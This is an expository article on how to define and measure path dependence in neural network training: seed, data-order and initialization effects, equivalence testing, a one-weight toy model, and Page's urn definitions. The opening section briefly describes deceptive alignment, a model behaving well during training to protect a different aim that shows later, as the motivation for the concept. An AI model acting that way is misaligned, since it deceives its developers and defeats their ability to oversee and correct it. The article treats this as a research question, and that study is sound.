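# Operational Definitions of Path Dependence in Neural Network Training

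## Training runs and the 2022 idea of path dependence

In machine learning, path dependence is the claim that how developers train a neural network affects the finished model, beyond the effects of the training data and objective. The order of the examples, the random numbers used at the start, or a change of settings halfway through might each have a lasting effect, or their effects might disappear by the end of training. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, adopted the term in 2022 because several of their arguments about future systems seemed to depend on whether the claim was true.

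### What happens in a training run

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers in it, the weights. Feed it a picture or a stretch of text and it computes an output; change the weights and the same picture gives a different output. To train it, the developer picks a loss, a number that is large when the network does badly on the training examples and small when it does well, and then lowers that number step by step. Cotra (2021), in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, gives the plain version. The connections start out with random strengths, so the network at first labels pictures wildly wrong, and training then strengthens some connections a little and weakens others, over and over. The rule for a single step, stochastic gradient descent, is short:

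$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \nabla L_{B_t}(w_t)$$

Here $w_t$ denotes all the weights after $t$ steps. The minibatch $B_t$ is a small set of training examples, and $L_{B_t}$ is the loss on those examples. The gradient $\nabla L_{B_t}$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the minus sign moves the weights the other way. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step and is a hyperparameter, a setting that the developer chooses rather than one the network learns.

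The starting weights $w_0$ and the order of the minibatches are random, and one number, the seed, usually fixes both. Large runs use more elaborate update rules than the one above, such as Adam, which keeps running averages of past gradients. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) counts such optimizers among the ways training carries its history forward.

Each training step starts where the previous one ended, so a run's history may affect its outcome. But it doesn't have to, because runs that start differently could still reach the same result.

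Language models are trained in several phases. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes training as a sequence in which each phase starts with the weights from the earlier phases. Pretraining comes first and uses a huge, varied body of text. Post-training comes last, with far less data and a narrower purpose, and some developers add a "midtraining" phase in between.

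*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of an open model with 32 billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining covered 5.5 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), midtraining another 100 billion, and a phase on long documents 100 billion more. In post-training, the model learned first by imitating worked answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, in which a checker rewards correct solutions. All this took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, or roughly $2.75 million at rental prices. Repeating it with ten seeds to see what the seed changes would cost ten times as much. The team also released checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training, so that outsiders can examine the model at intermediate stages.

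### Equally good in training, different elsewhere

A low training loss doesn't determine which function a model has learned. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that any number of functions fit a given set of training data perfectly but disagree on cases outside it.

*How likely is deceptive alignment?*, a published talk by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger (2022), illustrates this point with an example borrowed from Cotra. Suppose a network learns to sort pictures into two classes. In training, every picture in the first class shows a blue shape of one form, and every picture in the second shows a red shape of another form. A network that uses only colour and a network that uses only shape both classify every training picture correctly, so nobody could tell them apart by their training scores. If the colours are then swapped,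 the two networks give opposite answers on every picture. They agree on-distribution, meaning on pictures from the same source as the training data, but disagree off-distribution, meaning on pictures of a kind that training did not cover.

Inductive bias is whatever makes training arrive at one function that fits the data rather than another. Tom Mitchell defined it in 1980 as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from agreement with the training examples (quoted in *Deep Learning in Astrophysics*, 2025). Some biases restrict which functions a method can learn. For example, a method that can only fit straight lines will never return a curve. Other biases favor some of the available solutions over others, and Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls these soft inductive biases. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart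 Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, also count the initial weights as a source of bias, so in their usage the effect of the random seed may be part of a network's inductive bias.

Cotra's claim that networks usually pick colour is safer than Hubinger's statement to the audience that they always do. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, built training sets in which colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label equally well, then tested networks on pictures where these cues disagreed. Three quite different kinds of network almost always relied on colour, and the ranking of cues hardly changed across ten random initializations. But Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, had found a preference for shape over colour in networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection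 of photographs. The training data and the test design both affect such results, as *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) notes for the related comparison of shape and texture.

Cotra explains the preference for colour, where it occurs, by the order in which gradient descent finds solutions. If it first finds a network that recognizes red, that network already has perfect accuracy, and little pressure remains to find the one that recognizes the shape. Scimeca and colleagues explain the preference by the abundance of colour solutions. Because colour is the simpler cue, far more settings of the weights produce a colour detector than a shape detector. Both explanations predict the same winner, but their predictions could differ if someone first taught the network to go by shape and then trained it on the ambiguous pictures. The shape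 detector would already have almost no loss, so on Cotra's account it should stay as it is. If training instead drifts toward the most abundant kind of solution from any starting point, the network should eventually go by colour.

### Two worlds and eight properties

Hubinger had drawn a similar distinction in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which lists "reachability" separately from inductive bias among the things that affect which algorithms training finds. Gradient descent searches locally, so it can fail to reach a solution that scores very well if everything around that solution scores badly. Training needs a route along which performance more or less keeps improving.

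By the 2022 talk, this had become a contrast between a world of high path dependence and a world of low path dependence. The talk was about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training to protect a different aim that would show later. Such a model looks just like a well-meaning one during training, so Hubinger treated the choice between them as a matter of inductive bias. He thought those biases were poorly understood, so he made the argument separately for each world. In the high path-dependence world, different runs can end in very different models, and a forecaster has to ask what order things must develop in and how long and steep each route is. In the low path-dependence world, similar training processes converge on essentially the same simple solution, whatever happened early on. He cited experiments for each world and leaned slightly toward the low one.

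When a listener asked whether there were other possibilities, Hubinger said that a continuum lies between the two worlds. He added that a training process might have both kinds of predictability, so that its early stages indicate how it will end and separate runs all end alike. He kept the two worlds as a simplification.

A few weeks later, Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, defined path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. They divided the idea into eight properties, labelled A to H.

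- A, variance across runs. Train several times with different seeds. How much do the finished models differ, in how they generalize and in how they represent things internally?
- B, sensitivity to small changes in the set-up. Two laboratories follow broadly the same recipe but differ in every detail of implementation. Do they get similar models?
- C, distinct clusters. If models do differ, they might lie along a spectrum or fall into a few separate types. Given five closely related questions, for instance, each model might answer all five "yes" or all five "no", and never a mixture.
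- D, stability of clusters. A run might settle into one type early and stay there. A small nudge would then fade away, while a strong enough push would move the run to another type for good.
- E, predictive power of the mid-training model. Say an agent ends up pursuing the wrong goal in half of all runs. Could someone pause a run in the middle and tell which half it belongs to?
- F, sensitivity to early interventions. These are deliberate changes, such as a few special training examples or a little human feedback, that stop well before the end. How much of their effect is left in the final model?
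- G, survival of circuits. A circuit is a part of the network that does one identifiable piece of the computation. Early circuits might last to the end, or later and more efficient ones might replace them.
- H, a closed-form inductive bias. Given two candidate designs for the finished network, can a researcher tell which is likelier by inspection, say by counting components? Or must the researcher work through training stage by stage?

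A to H describe different things. A, B and C compare finished models, while D to G require examining checkpoints or changing something during a run. H concerns what kind of theory could predict the result, and Hebbar and Hubinger concede in a footnote that its connection to the others rests, for now, on "strong path-dependence vibes".

They group the listed properties, which could vary separately, because they "hypothesize without proof that they are correlated". They also suspect that a general factor of path dependence runs through all tasks, architectures and properties, but the post reports no experiment to support this. Their sketches show how whether training counts as path dependent could depend on when it stops. In one, two runs reach different end states, and a slow route may connect the two, but training stops before any run takes it. In another, the runs look different until late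 in training, when a new component arises and removes the difference.

### The two consistency questions

Hebbar and Hubinger also offer two quantities that are simpler than the list. The first is how well the model in the middle of a run predicts the final model of that run. The second is how well the final model of one run predicts the final model of another run with slightly different settings. They call these consistency over time and consistency between runs, but within-run persistence and between-run consistency are clearer names.

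A single scale from low to high path dependence assumes a trade-off between how much runs agree and how well the middle of a run predicts its outcome. Under this assumption, the middle of a run should show which way it is heading when runs differ, while runs that agree may do so because late changes overwrite what was there midway. Hebbar and Hubinger left open whether the trade-off is real.

An earlier result fits the single scale badly. Ritter and colleagues trained 15 networks of the same design from different seeds, and all 15 reached nearly identical accuracy. They showed each network an object together with two others, one matching it in shape and one in colour, and recorded how often the network chose the shape match. The average at the end of training was 63%, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between networks. The figure also swung widely within single runs during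 training. The strength of the preference therefore varied both between runs and over time, a combination that the single scale cannot represent. The spread between networks is modest, since the test had only 50 such sets of pictures and 5 points is two or three of them. Every network also came to prefer shape, so a researcher who asked only which cue each network preferred would call these runs consistent.

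The answer can also depend on which property of the model one compares. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small networks from identical weights to recognize handwritten digits. One network in each pair trained on 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, the other did the reverse, and both then trained on the same long stream of all ten digits. In 16 of 20 pairs, the two accuracies came within 0.2 percentage points of each other, so the early order had almost no lasting effect on accuracy. The internal representations still differed measurably, and the paired networks disagreed on about 3% of test images.

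Other writers use the phrase in still other ways. In *Same features, different encodings* (2025), a physics talk, the paths are two styles of learning: steady improvement and "grokking", where a network generalizes only after a long stretch of overtraining. According to *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, there is also no agreed test yet that separates the effects of the optimizer's memory, the order of the data and the path the weights took.

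In the comments under Hebbar and Hubinger's post, readers disagreed about path dependence because they used the term differently. One was ready to bet that most current architectures have basically no path dependence, given how well results replicate. Another disagreed, citing a toy network trained with a penalty on the size of its weights for about 100 steps. After the penalty was removed, the network's boundary between classes remained different for at least 5,000 further steps. This reader argued that a brief intervention could change the result of training even if almost every random start led to the same one. The reply was that such an intervention would probably work but should not be called path dependence, because the path makes basically no difference across the runs that training ordinarily produces. The two sides expected the same experimental results, but one was considering a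 change of seed and the other a deliberate intervention, and "path dependence" can refer to the effects of either.

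## A definition in four parts: what is varied, what is measured, how difference is scored, and when

To settle disputes like the one under Hebbar and Hubinger's post, a definition has to specify what changes between runs, which property to compare, how to score a difference, and when in training to make the comparison.

### Training as a function

The training procedure is everything that turns a dataset and a starting point into a trained model, including the architecture, optimizer, learning-rate schedule, and stopping rule. An input to training is anything that may vary from run to run, such as the initial weights, the order of the data, a hyperparameter, or an intervention (a deliberate, temporary change). An outcome is the property of the trained model being compared between runs. Each pairing of one input with one outcome gives a separate claim of path dependence.

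Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, write training as a single step applied $T$ times. The final weights are then a function of the initial weights and of a list of random factors, which covers the choice of minibatches, random alterations of the examples, and small irregularities in the hardware. Once the random factors are fixed, the initial weights settle the result. The same idea works for any input. Call the input under study $a$ and everything else $r$, so that the weights after $T$ steps are $w_T = F_T(a, r)$. Let $m$ be the outcome and $d$ a distance between two values of it. Changing the input from $a$ to $a'$ then has the expected effect

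$$\Delta_T = \mathbb{E}_r\Big[\, d\big(m(F_T(a, r)),\; m(F_T(a', r))\big) \Big]$$

Training is path dependent for this pairing of input and outcome, at length $T$ and tolerance $\varepsilon$, if $\Delta_T$ is greater than $\varepsilon$. If the input is random, as the initial weights are, the average is also taken over pairs of its sampled values. The distance has to suit the outcome. It can be the difference between two losses, for example, or for predictions it could be how often two models disagree.

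Without a tolerance, almost every pair of runs would count as path dependent, since two runs rarely end with exactly the same weights. In a position paper for ICML 2026, Glukhov makes the more general complaint that people treat trained systems as the same or different without defining sameness. Even at a fixed tolerance, whether a pair counts as path dependent can depend on which outcome is measured. For most of Mutlu's pairs of digit networks, the two accuracies differ by no more than one percentage point, but the networks disagree on more than one percent of individual images.

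Holding $r$ fixed takes care. If one stream of random numbers supplies both the initial weights and the data order, adding a layer uses more numbers for the weights and so changes the data order too. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, recommend a separate, recorded stream for each source of randomness. Kwok and colleagues avoid the problem by branching. They train a network to some step, copy it, add a small disturbance to one copy, and train both copies on identical minibatches to the end.

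They also argue that this gives a lower bound on the instability of ordinary training, where the two copies would also see different random factors. The bound needn't hold for every outcome. Suppose each run ends at +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the disturbance always reverses the result. The two copies then always differ if they share the same randomness, but differ only half the time if their randomness is independent. A measured distance is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the runs shared their random factors.

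The definition requires comparing runs, but not everyone who uses the phrase does this. *Mode Dynamics* (2026) uses "path dependence" to describe whether, within a single run, the effect of a given change to the weights depends on the current weights.

### Average effects and claims of no difference

Researchers more often report a simpler quantity than $\Delta_T$, the average treatment effect, which statisticians use for drug trials. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis adapt it to training. Let $M$ be a number computed from one model, such as its accuracy, and let $f_T^{(1,s)}$ and $f_T^{(0,s)}$ be the models that seed $s$ produces with and without the change. Then

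$$\mathrm{ATE} = \mathbb{E}_s\Big[ M\big(f_T^{(1,s)}\big) - M\big(f_T^{(0,s)}\big) \Big]$$

The estimate is the mean difference over the seeds tried. Each seed is used in both conditions, so a seed that happens to give good models raises both numbers, and its effect cancels in the subtraction.

In one example from Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, the experimenter pauses a run, copies its full state, and sets the optimizer's running averages of past gradients to zero in one of the two copies. Both copies see the same minibatches for a short window and then continue to step $T$. The window should match the lifetime of what the experimenter disturbed. If a running average keeps a fraction $\beta$ of its old value at each step, a past gradient loses half its influence after $\log 0.5 / \log \beta$ steps, which is about 7 steps for $\beta = 0.9$ and 69 for $\beta = 0.99$. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis suggest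 a window of one or two such half-lives, and at least five seeds if compute allows.

With only five seeds, it is easy to miss a real effect. Suppose five pairs of runs give accuracy differences of +0.6, −0.4, +0.9, −0.7 and +0.1 percentage points. The mean is 0.1, and an ordinary t-test finds no significant difference (p is about 0.75). Reporting that the change has no effect would be a mistake. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, call this one of the most widespread misreadings in science. A non-significant result can mean that there is no difference worth caring about, or that the data were too few or too noisy to show one.

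An equivalence test separates these possibilities. The experimenter first states a margin $\varepsilon$ below which a difference would not matter. The experimenter then uses the two one-sided tests procedure (TOST) to test the hypothesis that the true average effect is $\varepsilon$ or more and the hypothesis that it is $-\varepsilon$ or less, and can claim equivalence only if both are rejected. At the usual 5% level, this means checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$.

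For the five differences above, the interval runs from about −0.54 to 0.74. With a margin of 0.5, the result is inconclusive because the runs establish neither a difference nor its absence. If fifty seeds gave the same five differences ten times each, the mean would still be 0.1, but the interval would shrink to between −0.04 and 0.24, which would justify the claim of no material average effect. With even more seeds, a true effect of 0.1 would become statistically significant but still be too small to matter, which Tomek and colleagues also count as a legitimate result.

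Researchers have to choose the margin before they see the data, and no formula supplies it. Tomek and colleagues suggest asking what size of effect would change a decision. For a language model, that might be the smallest rise in the rate of harmful answers that would make its developer hold back a release.

### Effects that an average hides

The fifty invented runs have a property that the equivalence test cannot detect. Ignore the signs, and the change moved accuracy by 0.54 points in a typical run, which is more than the margin. The average effect is negligible because gains and losses cancel. For any such differences $X$,

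$$\big|\mathbb{E}[X]\big| \le \mathbb{E}\big[|X|\big]$$

so a small expected distance guarantees a small average effect, but a small average effect guarantees nothing about the distance. The definition above uses the distance for this reason. To show that a pairing is not path dependent, an experimenter has to show that the upper confidence limit on the expected distance falls below the tolerance. There is no lower side to test, because a distance is never negative.

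An average can hide effects on individuals, a problem statisticians have long known from medicine. Du and Li (2026), in *Sharp Design-based Inference for Quantiles of Individual Treatment Effects*, note that a treatment can help on average while harming most of the people who receive it. The hypothesis of no average effect is therefore much weaker than Ronald Fisher's hypothesis, which *Treatment Effect Quantiles in Stratified Randomized Experiments and Matched Observational Studies* (2022) describes as an effect of zero for every unit. Saying that individual training runs are path dependent means rejecting something close to Fisher's hypothesis.

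In medicine, individual effects mostly can't be observed. A patient either takes the drug or doesn't, so a trial shows the distribution of outcomes in each group but not what each patient's outcome would have been in the other group. In neural network training, a developer who controls the random factors can run the same seed with and without the change and observe the individual effect directly. This isn't possible when comparing finished models from two laboratories, because nobody knows what either laboratory's run would have produced under the other's settings.

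It also weakens if the two runs stop sharing their data order. In the branching experiment of Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, the minibatches match only during the window, and afterwards each copy may shuffle its data differently. With enough seeds, this randomness cancels out of an average effect, but it still adds to the distance between the copies. To measure how much shuffling alone contributes, the experimenter would need a second pair of copies that differ only in their shuffling.

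This kind of spread matters even to someone who cares only about averages. In *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, Sweeney (2026) continued training a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, on two mixtures of mathematics and code, with 25 shuffles of the data for each mixture. At the highest of three learning rates, the mixtures' average losses differed by 0.0013, while shuffling alone produced a standard deviation of 0.0042. Comparing one run of each mixture would have ranked them in the wrong order about 44% of the time. By Sweeney's formula, detecting the difference with 80% probability would take roughly 170 seeds per mixture.

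### A model with one weight

A network small enough to solve by hand shows how the verdict depends on the pairing. It has one weight, $w$, takes in two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and computes

$$f(x) = w^2 x_1 + w x_2$$

In every training example $x_2$ is 0 and the correct answer is $x_1$. The second term vanishes, which leaves an error of $(w^2 - 1)x_1$. If $x_1$ has mean zero and variance one, the average squared error is

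$$L(w) = (w^2 - 1)^2$$

The graph of this loss has two valleys, at $w = 1$ and $w = -1$, and a hill between them at $w = 0$. The gradient is $4w(w^2 - 1)$, so one step of gradient descent gives

$$w_{t+1} = w_t\,\big[\,1 + 4\eta\,(1 - w_t^2)\,\big]$$

While $w$ lies between −1 and 1, the bracket is greater than one, so each step moves $w$ away from zero without changing its sign. With a learning rate of 0.05, a run that starts at 0.1 reaches 0.24 after 5 steps and 0.99 after 20, then approaches 1. A run that starts at −0.1 takes the same values with a minus sign. One run ends with the function $x_1 + x_2$ and the other with $x_1 - x_2$.

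| Outcome compared | Run ending at $w = 1$ | Run ending at $w = -1$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer to a familiar example, (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer to an unfamiliar example, (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Answer to an unfamiliar example, (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |

When the sign of the initial weight varies, training is strongly path dependent in its off-distribution answers but not in its loss or on-distribution answers. No amount of additional training data of the same kind would reveal this difference, because the two functions agree wherever $x_2$ is 0.

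Changing the data order has no such effect. A minibatch in which the average of $x_1^2$ is $s$ replaces $4\eta$ with $4\eta s$ in the update. Since $s$ is never negative, reordering the minibatches can speed $w$ up or slow it down, but it cannot move $w$ across zero if the steps are small.

The model also gives an extreme example of an effect that averages hide. If we draw many initial weights from a distribution symmetric about zero, train from each, then flip the sign of each initial weight and train again, about half the runs end in each valley both times. The mean, the spread and every other statistic of the group of final weights are unchanged, although every run now gives a different output for the input (0, 1).

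The result also depends on the stated length of training. Runs that start at $w = 0.1$ and $w = 0.2$ both converge to $w = 1$. After 5 steps they have reached 0.24 and 0.46, so the starting point still makes a difference at a tolerance of 0.1 on the weight. After 20 steps the gap is 0.01, which is within the tolerance.

Random disturbances can even erase the difference between starting in one valley and starting in the other. Shirokoff and Zaleski (2024), in *Convergence of Markov Chains for Constant Step-size Stochastic Gradient Descent*, analyse a loss that is exactly one quarter of this one. Each step adds a push of fixed strength $\lambda$, randomly to the left or the right. They prove that, if the learning rate is small enough, the long-run behaviour depends on whether $\lambda$ exceeds $2/(3\sqrt{3})$, about 0.385, which is the steepest slope on the inner sides of the two valleys. A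 weaker push cannot get a run up the steepest part, so a run that has settled in one valley stays there and its start continues to matter. With a stronger push, runs cross back and forth, and their long-run distribution is the same wherever they began. A standard approximation that treats the pushes as continuous noise predicts crossings in both cases, which Shirokoff and Zaleski show is wrong for the weaker push.

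Where crossing is possible it may still take far too long to matter. For an example with several valleys, *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes* (2025) estimates the average time to reach the lowest one as roughly

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{2h}{\eta\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $h$ is the height of the decisive climb and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise. Halving the learning rate squares this figure, so an expected wait of a thousand steps becomes a million. Training could be path dependent at every length that anyone can afford and yet not in the limit of endless training.

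### Page's urns

Social scientists also argued over the term, which they applied to the histories of keyboards, laws and governments. The political scientist Scott Page complained that "path dependence" had become a fashionable way of saying that history matters. In *Path Dependence* (2006), he replaced that usage with several definitions, which he illustrated with coloured balls in an urn.

A process is outcome-dependent if what happens in one period depends on what happened before. It is equilibrium-dependent if the long-run distribution of outcomes depends on the past. Suppose an urn starts with one maroon and one brown ball, and each ball drawn is put back with a new ball of the opposite colour. Each draw affects the odds of the next, so the process is outcome-dependent. But it is not equilibrium-dependent, because a surplus of either colour corrects itself and the proportions always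 tend to half and half.

For a training run, the outcome in a period is a checkpoint, and the equilibrium is the distribution of checkpoints that would result if training never stopped. Shirokoff and Zaleski's strong pushes make training outcome-dependent only, while their weak pushes make it equilibrium-dependent too. Developers use models from runs that stopped, so $\Delta_T$ is defined for the outcome at step $T$. Equilibrium dependence is the dependence that remains as $T$ grows without limit. However, Jackson and Kollman (2012), in *Modeling, Measuring, and Distinguishing Path Dependence, Outcome Dependence, and Outcome Independence*, use "path dependence" only for equilibrium dependence. By their usage, a difference that would fade after another year of training is not path dependence, even if the developer ships the model today.

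Page also separates dependence on the order of past events from dependence only on which events occurred. He calls the latter "phat" dependence, an anagram of "path". His main example is the Pólya urn, in which each drawn ball goes back together with another of its own colour. The proportion of maroon balls can settle at any value, so the history of draws matters a great deal, but their order doesn't. An urn that starts with one ball of each colour holds four maroon balls and two brown after three maroon draws and one brown, in any order. In another of Page's urns, the number of added balls doubles with each draw, so order matters. The sequence maroon, brown, maroon, maroon, brown leaves 14 maroon balls and 19 brown, while drawing the three maroons first leaves 8 and 25.

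David (2005), in *Path Dependence*, calls a random process path dependent if it is non-ergodic, which means roughly that its history never stops affecting it. The Pólya urn is path dependent by that definition but only phat-dependent by Page's.

In training, the test is to present the same examples in a different order. Sweeney calculates the expected effect over a short stretch. Plain gradient descent adds up the same gradients in either order, except that the first step slightly moves the point at which the second gradient is computed. This changes the result by an amount proportional to $\eta^2$, so plain gradient descent is close to phat-dependent over such a stretch. The widely used optimizer AdamW is not, because its running averages go on applying an early gradient for many steps. In Sweeney's calculation for a window of 16 steps, a gradient at the first position has a weight of 0.815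 by the end, while one at the last position has a weight of 0.100. Reordering therefore has an effect proportional to $\eta$, which is much larger than $\eta^2$ when $\eta$ is small. This result is local to the window, and repeated reshuffling can average the effect out over a longer run.

Page calls a process state-dependent if a limited set of present facts contains everything about the past that affects what happens next. Training fits this definition if the state includes enough, but the weights alone are not enough. *Process-Tensor Tomography of SGD* (2026) shows by experiment that the effect of a fixed training step depends on the step before it, through the optimizer's stored averages, and that resetting those averages removes the dependence. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis therefore include in the state, along with the weights, the optimizer's averages, the data sampler's position and random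 state, and anything else the program stores. Given all of that, the next step is independent of earlier history.

Path dependence is still possible. Someone with the full state at step 1,000 needs no history to continue the run, but a different history would have led to a different state, and the two runs may never reach the same state again. Page states a theorem that the long-run distribution is unique, whatever the starting state, if the number of states is finite, the rule for moving between them never changes, and every state can eventually lead to every other. Real training usually breaks the second condition, since most schedules lower the learning rate during the run. Billions of weights also have so many possible settings that reaching equilibrium may take too long for the prediction to be meaningful, as Page warns for big systems generally.

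Page's last distinction is between early path dependence and sensitivity to initial conditions. A deterministic system is sensitive to initial conditions if a slightly different start can lead to a very different end. The one-weight model is sensitive near zero, where 0.001 and −0.001 lead to opposite valleys, but not between 0.1 and 0.2. Early path dependence occurs in random processes, when early events change the odds of later ones. If the model starts near zero and receives Shirokoff and Zaleski's weak pushes, several early pushes to the right make the right-hand valley more likely but not certain. Once the run is inside a valley, the outcome is settled. An experiment like that of Kwok and colleagues, with all random factors fixed, measures sensitivity to initial conditions. Measuring early path dependence requires repeating the later part of training many times from the same early checkpoint,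 with fresh randomness each time, and examining the distribution of results.

### Between-run consistency and within-run persistence

The definition compares finished models, so it covers between-run consistency. Within-run persistence needs a different comparison, between a checkpoint at some step $t$ and the final model of the same run:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\, d\big(m(w_t),\, m(w_T)\big) \big]$$

A small value means high persistence. Two hypothetical cases show that the trade-off implied by the single scale in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* need not hold.

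Suppose many networks are trained on the ambiguous pictures from Hubinger's talk, and the outcome is whether a network follows colour or shape when the two cues conflict. In one batch, every network follows colour at the midpoint and at the end. Any two finished networks agree, and every midpoint checkpoint agrees with its own final model, so consistency and persistence are both perfect. In another batch, half the networks follow each cue at the midpoint. A temporary sharp rise in the learning rate then erases what each network had learned about the cues, and each settles on one again by chance. Two finished networks now agree half the time, as do a checkpoint and its own final model, which is no better than guessing between two cues.

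| Cue at the midpoint | Cue at the end | Two finished runs agree | Midpoint and end of one run agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| All colour | All colour | 100% | 100% |
| Half colour, half shape | Half and half, unrelated to the midpoint | 50% | 50% |
| Half colour, half shape | Each run keeps its cue | 50% | 100% |
| Half colour, half shape | All colour | 100% | 50% |

The last two rows are the ends of the single scale. The one-weight model with random starts belongs in the third row because the sign of $w$ differs between runs but never changes during a run.

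Early checks can mislead in the first row. Midpoint checkpoints predict the final cue perfectly there, but any other finished run would predict it just as well, so a checkpoint adds no information specific to its own run. Only in the third row can a developer learn something from a run's midpoint checkpoint that the other runs could not reveal. A developer cannot distinguish the first row from the fourth using only finished models, or the first from the third using only the checkpoints of a single run that keeps to colour. Distinguishing all four rows requires several runs and saved checkpoints from each.

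## Random inputs: initialization, data order and self-generated data

The simplest way to compare training runs is to change the seed and train again. If the finished models differ, some random input caused the difference, but the comparison can't show which one, because the seed usually fixes both the initial weights and the data order. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) uses the same seed for every other random operation too. In image recognition, these often include augmentation, the random flipping, shifting and masking of pictures so that the network rarely gets exactly the same one twice. In reinforcement learning, they include the model's own choices of action.

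Training runs with the same seed can still differ, because computers round the result of every addition and a sum can therefore depend on the order of its terms. In standard double precision, adding 0.1 to 0.2 and then adding 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.1 to the sum of 0.2 and 0.3 gives 0.6. A graphics processor splits long sums among many units and may combine the partial results in a different order each time. An experiment that fixes all random factors, like that of Kwok and colleagues, therefore needs deterministic routines as well as a fixed seed.

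### A seed for each source

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, used separate random seeds for the initial weights, the data order and the data augmentation. Jordan trained nine-layer image classifiers (ResNet-9) on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Jordan fixed two of the seeds, varied the third, and compared the spread in test accuracy with the spread when all three varied, using 4,000 runs per condition.

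After one epoch (one pass through the training pictures), accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.33 percentage points when the initial weights, data order and augmentation all varied. As expected, varying only one of them gave less variance, by 25 to 40%. After 64 epochs, varying only the initial weights gave a standard deviation of 0.158 points, compared with 0.160 when all three varied. With 4,000 runs, each figure is uncertain by about 0.002, so the two are statistically indistinguishable. Varying only the data order or only the augmentation also gave about as much variation as varying all three.

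One source alone could not produce the full variation if each source added a separate share. Variances of separate contributions add up, so if three equal contributions gave a total standard deviation of 0.160 points, one alone would give 0.160/√3, or about 0.092 points. But sources can also act in combination. Suppose a run ends well if two coins land the same way up and badly if they don't. The odds stay even whichever coin is fixed, so it makes no sense to ask which coin causes the variation. Jordan's figures resemble this. Fixing the data order removes almost none of the variance, but it would remove part of it if some orders were better than others whatever the initial weights.

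Jordan also trained pairs of networks with all three seeds identical, except that one randomly chosen weight in one of the networks was 0.1% larger at the start. After 128 epochs, the paired networks disagreed on 5.14% of the test pictures on average. Networks with entirely different seeds disagreed on 5.19%. Changing only the first minibatch, or only the numerical precision of the first step, had a similar effect. When training is this sensitive, almost any disturbance near the start produces nearly all the variation there is, and further disturbances add little. (Whether a spread in test accuracy means that some of the networks are really better is a separate question, which belongs with the results on loss.)

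Earlier studies disagreed about which source of randomness matters most. By Jordan's account, Fort and colleagues (2019) and Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) found that initialization mattered more than data order, while Bouthillier and colleagues (2021) found the reverse. Summers and Dinneen (2021) found that changing a single bit in the starting weights was enough to produce the full variation between runs, a result Jordan reproduced only for long runs. Ranking the sources makes sense when they contribute separately, which in Jordan's experiments they did only in runs shorter than about 16 epochs.

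The results above concern networks that start from random weights. Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks are orders of magnitude more stable. Stability varied greatly between tasks, however, and more pretraining sometimes made a language model less stable.

### The draw and the scale of the initial weights

The phrase "initial weights" covers two inputs as well. In the networks that Das and colleagues trained, each initial weight in the main layers is

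$$W_{ij} = \frac{\sigma_w}{\sqrt{n}}\, z_{ij}$$

where $n$ is the number of values that feed into the unit and $z_{ij}$ is a random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one. The seed determines the draw, $z$. The developer chooses the scale, $\sigma_w$, so the scale is a hyperparameter. Jordan compared different draws at the same scale. Das and colleagues asked whether the scale still affects a network's accuracy at the end of training.

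Their measure, which they call initialization memory, averages the results over seeds at each scale and then subtracts the lowest average from the highest:

$$\mathrm{Mem} = \max_{\sigma}\, \mathbb{E}_s\big[m(\sigma, s)\big] - \min_{\sigma}\, \mathbb{E}_s\big[m(\sigma, s)\big]$$

In the main experiments, $m(\sigma, s)$ is the test accuracy of a run with scale $\sigma$ and seed $s$, taken at the checkpoint with the lowest loss on a separate set of validation images. The measure equals the largest average treatment effect between any two scales. It averages over seeds before comparing scales, so it does not capture the effect of the random draw.

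The main experiment combined 25 scales, from 0.1 to 2.5, with five optimizers, five batch sizes and ten seeds, for a total of 6,250 networks. The networks again had nine layers and were trained on CIFAR-10, each for 300 epochs with a learning rate that started low, at 0.001, and then decreased. With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and minibatches of 128, training accuracy was above 99.5% at every scale, but test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, a spread of 26.5 points before rounding. The draw mattered little by comparison, with a standard deviation between seeds of 0.3 to 0.7 points at each of the five scales for which Das and colleagues list it.

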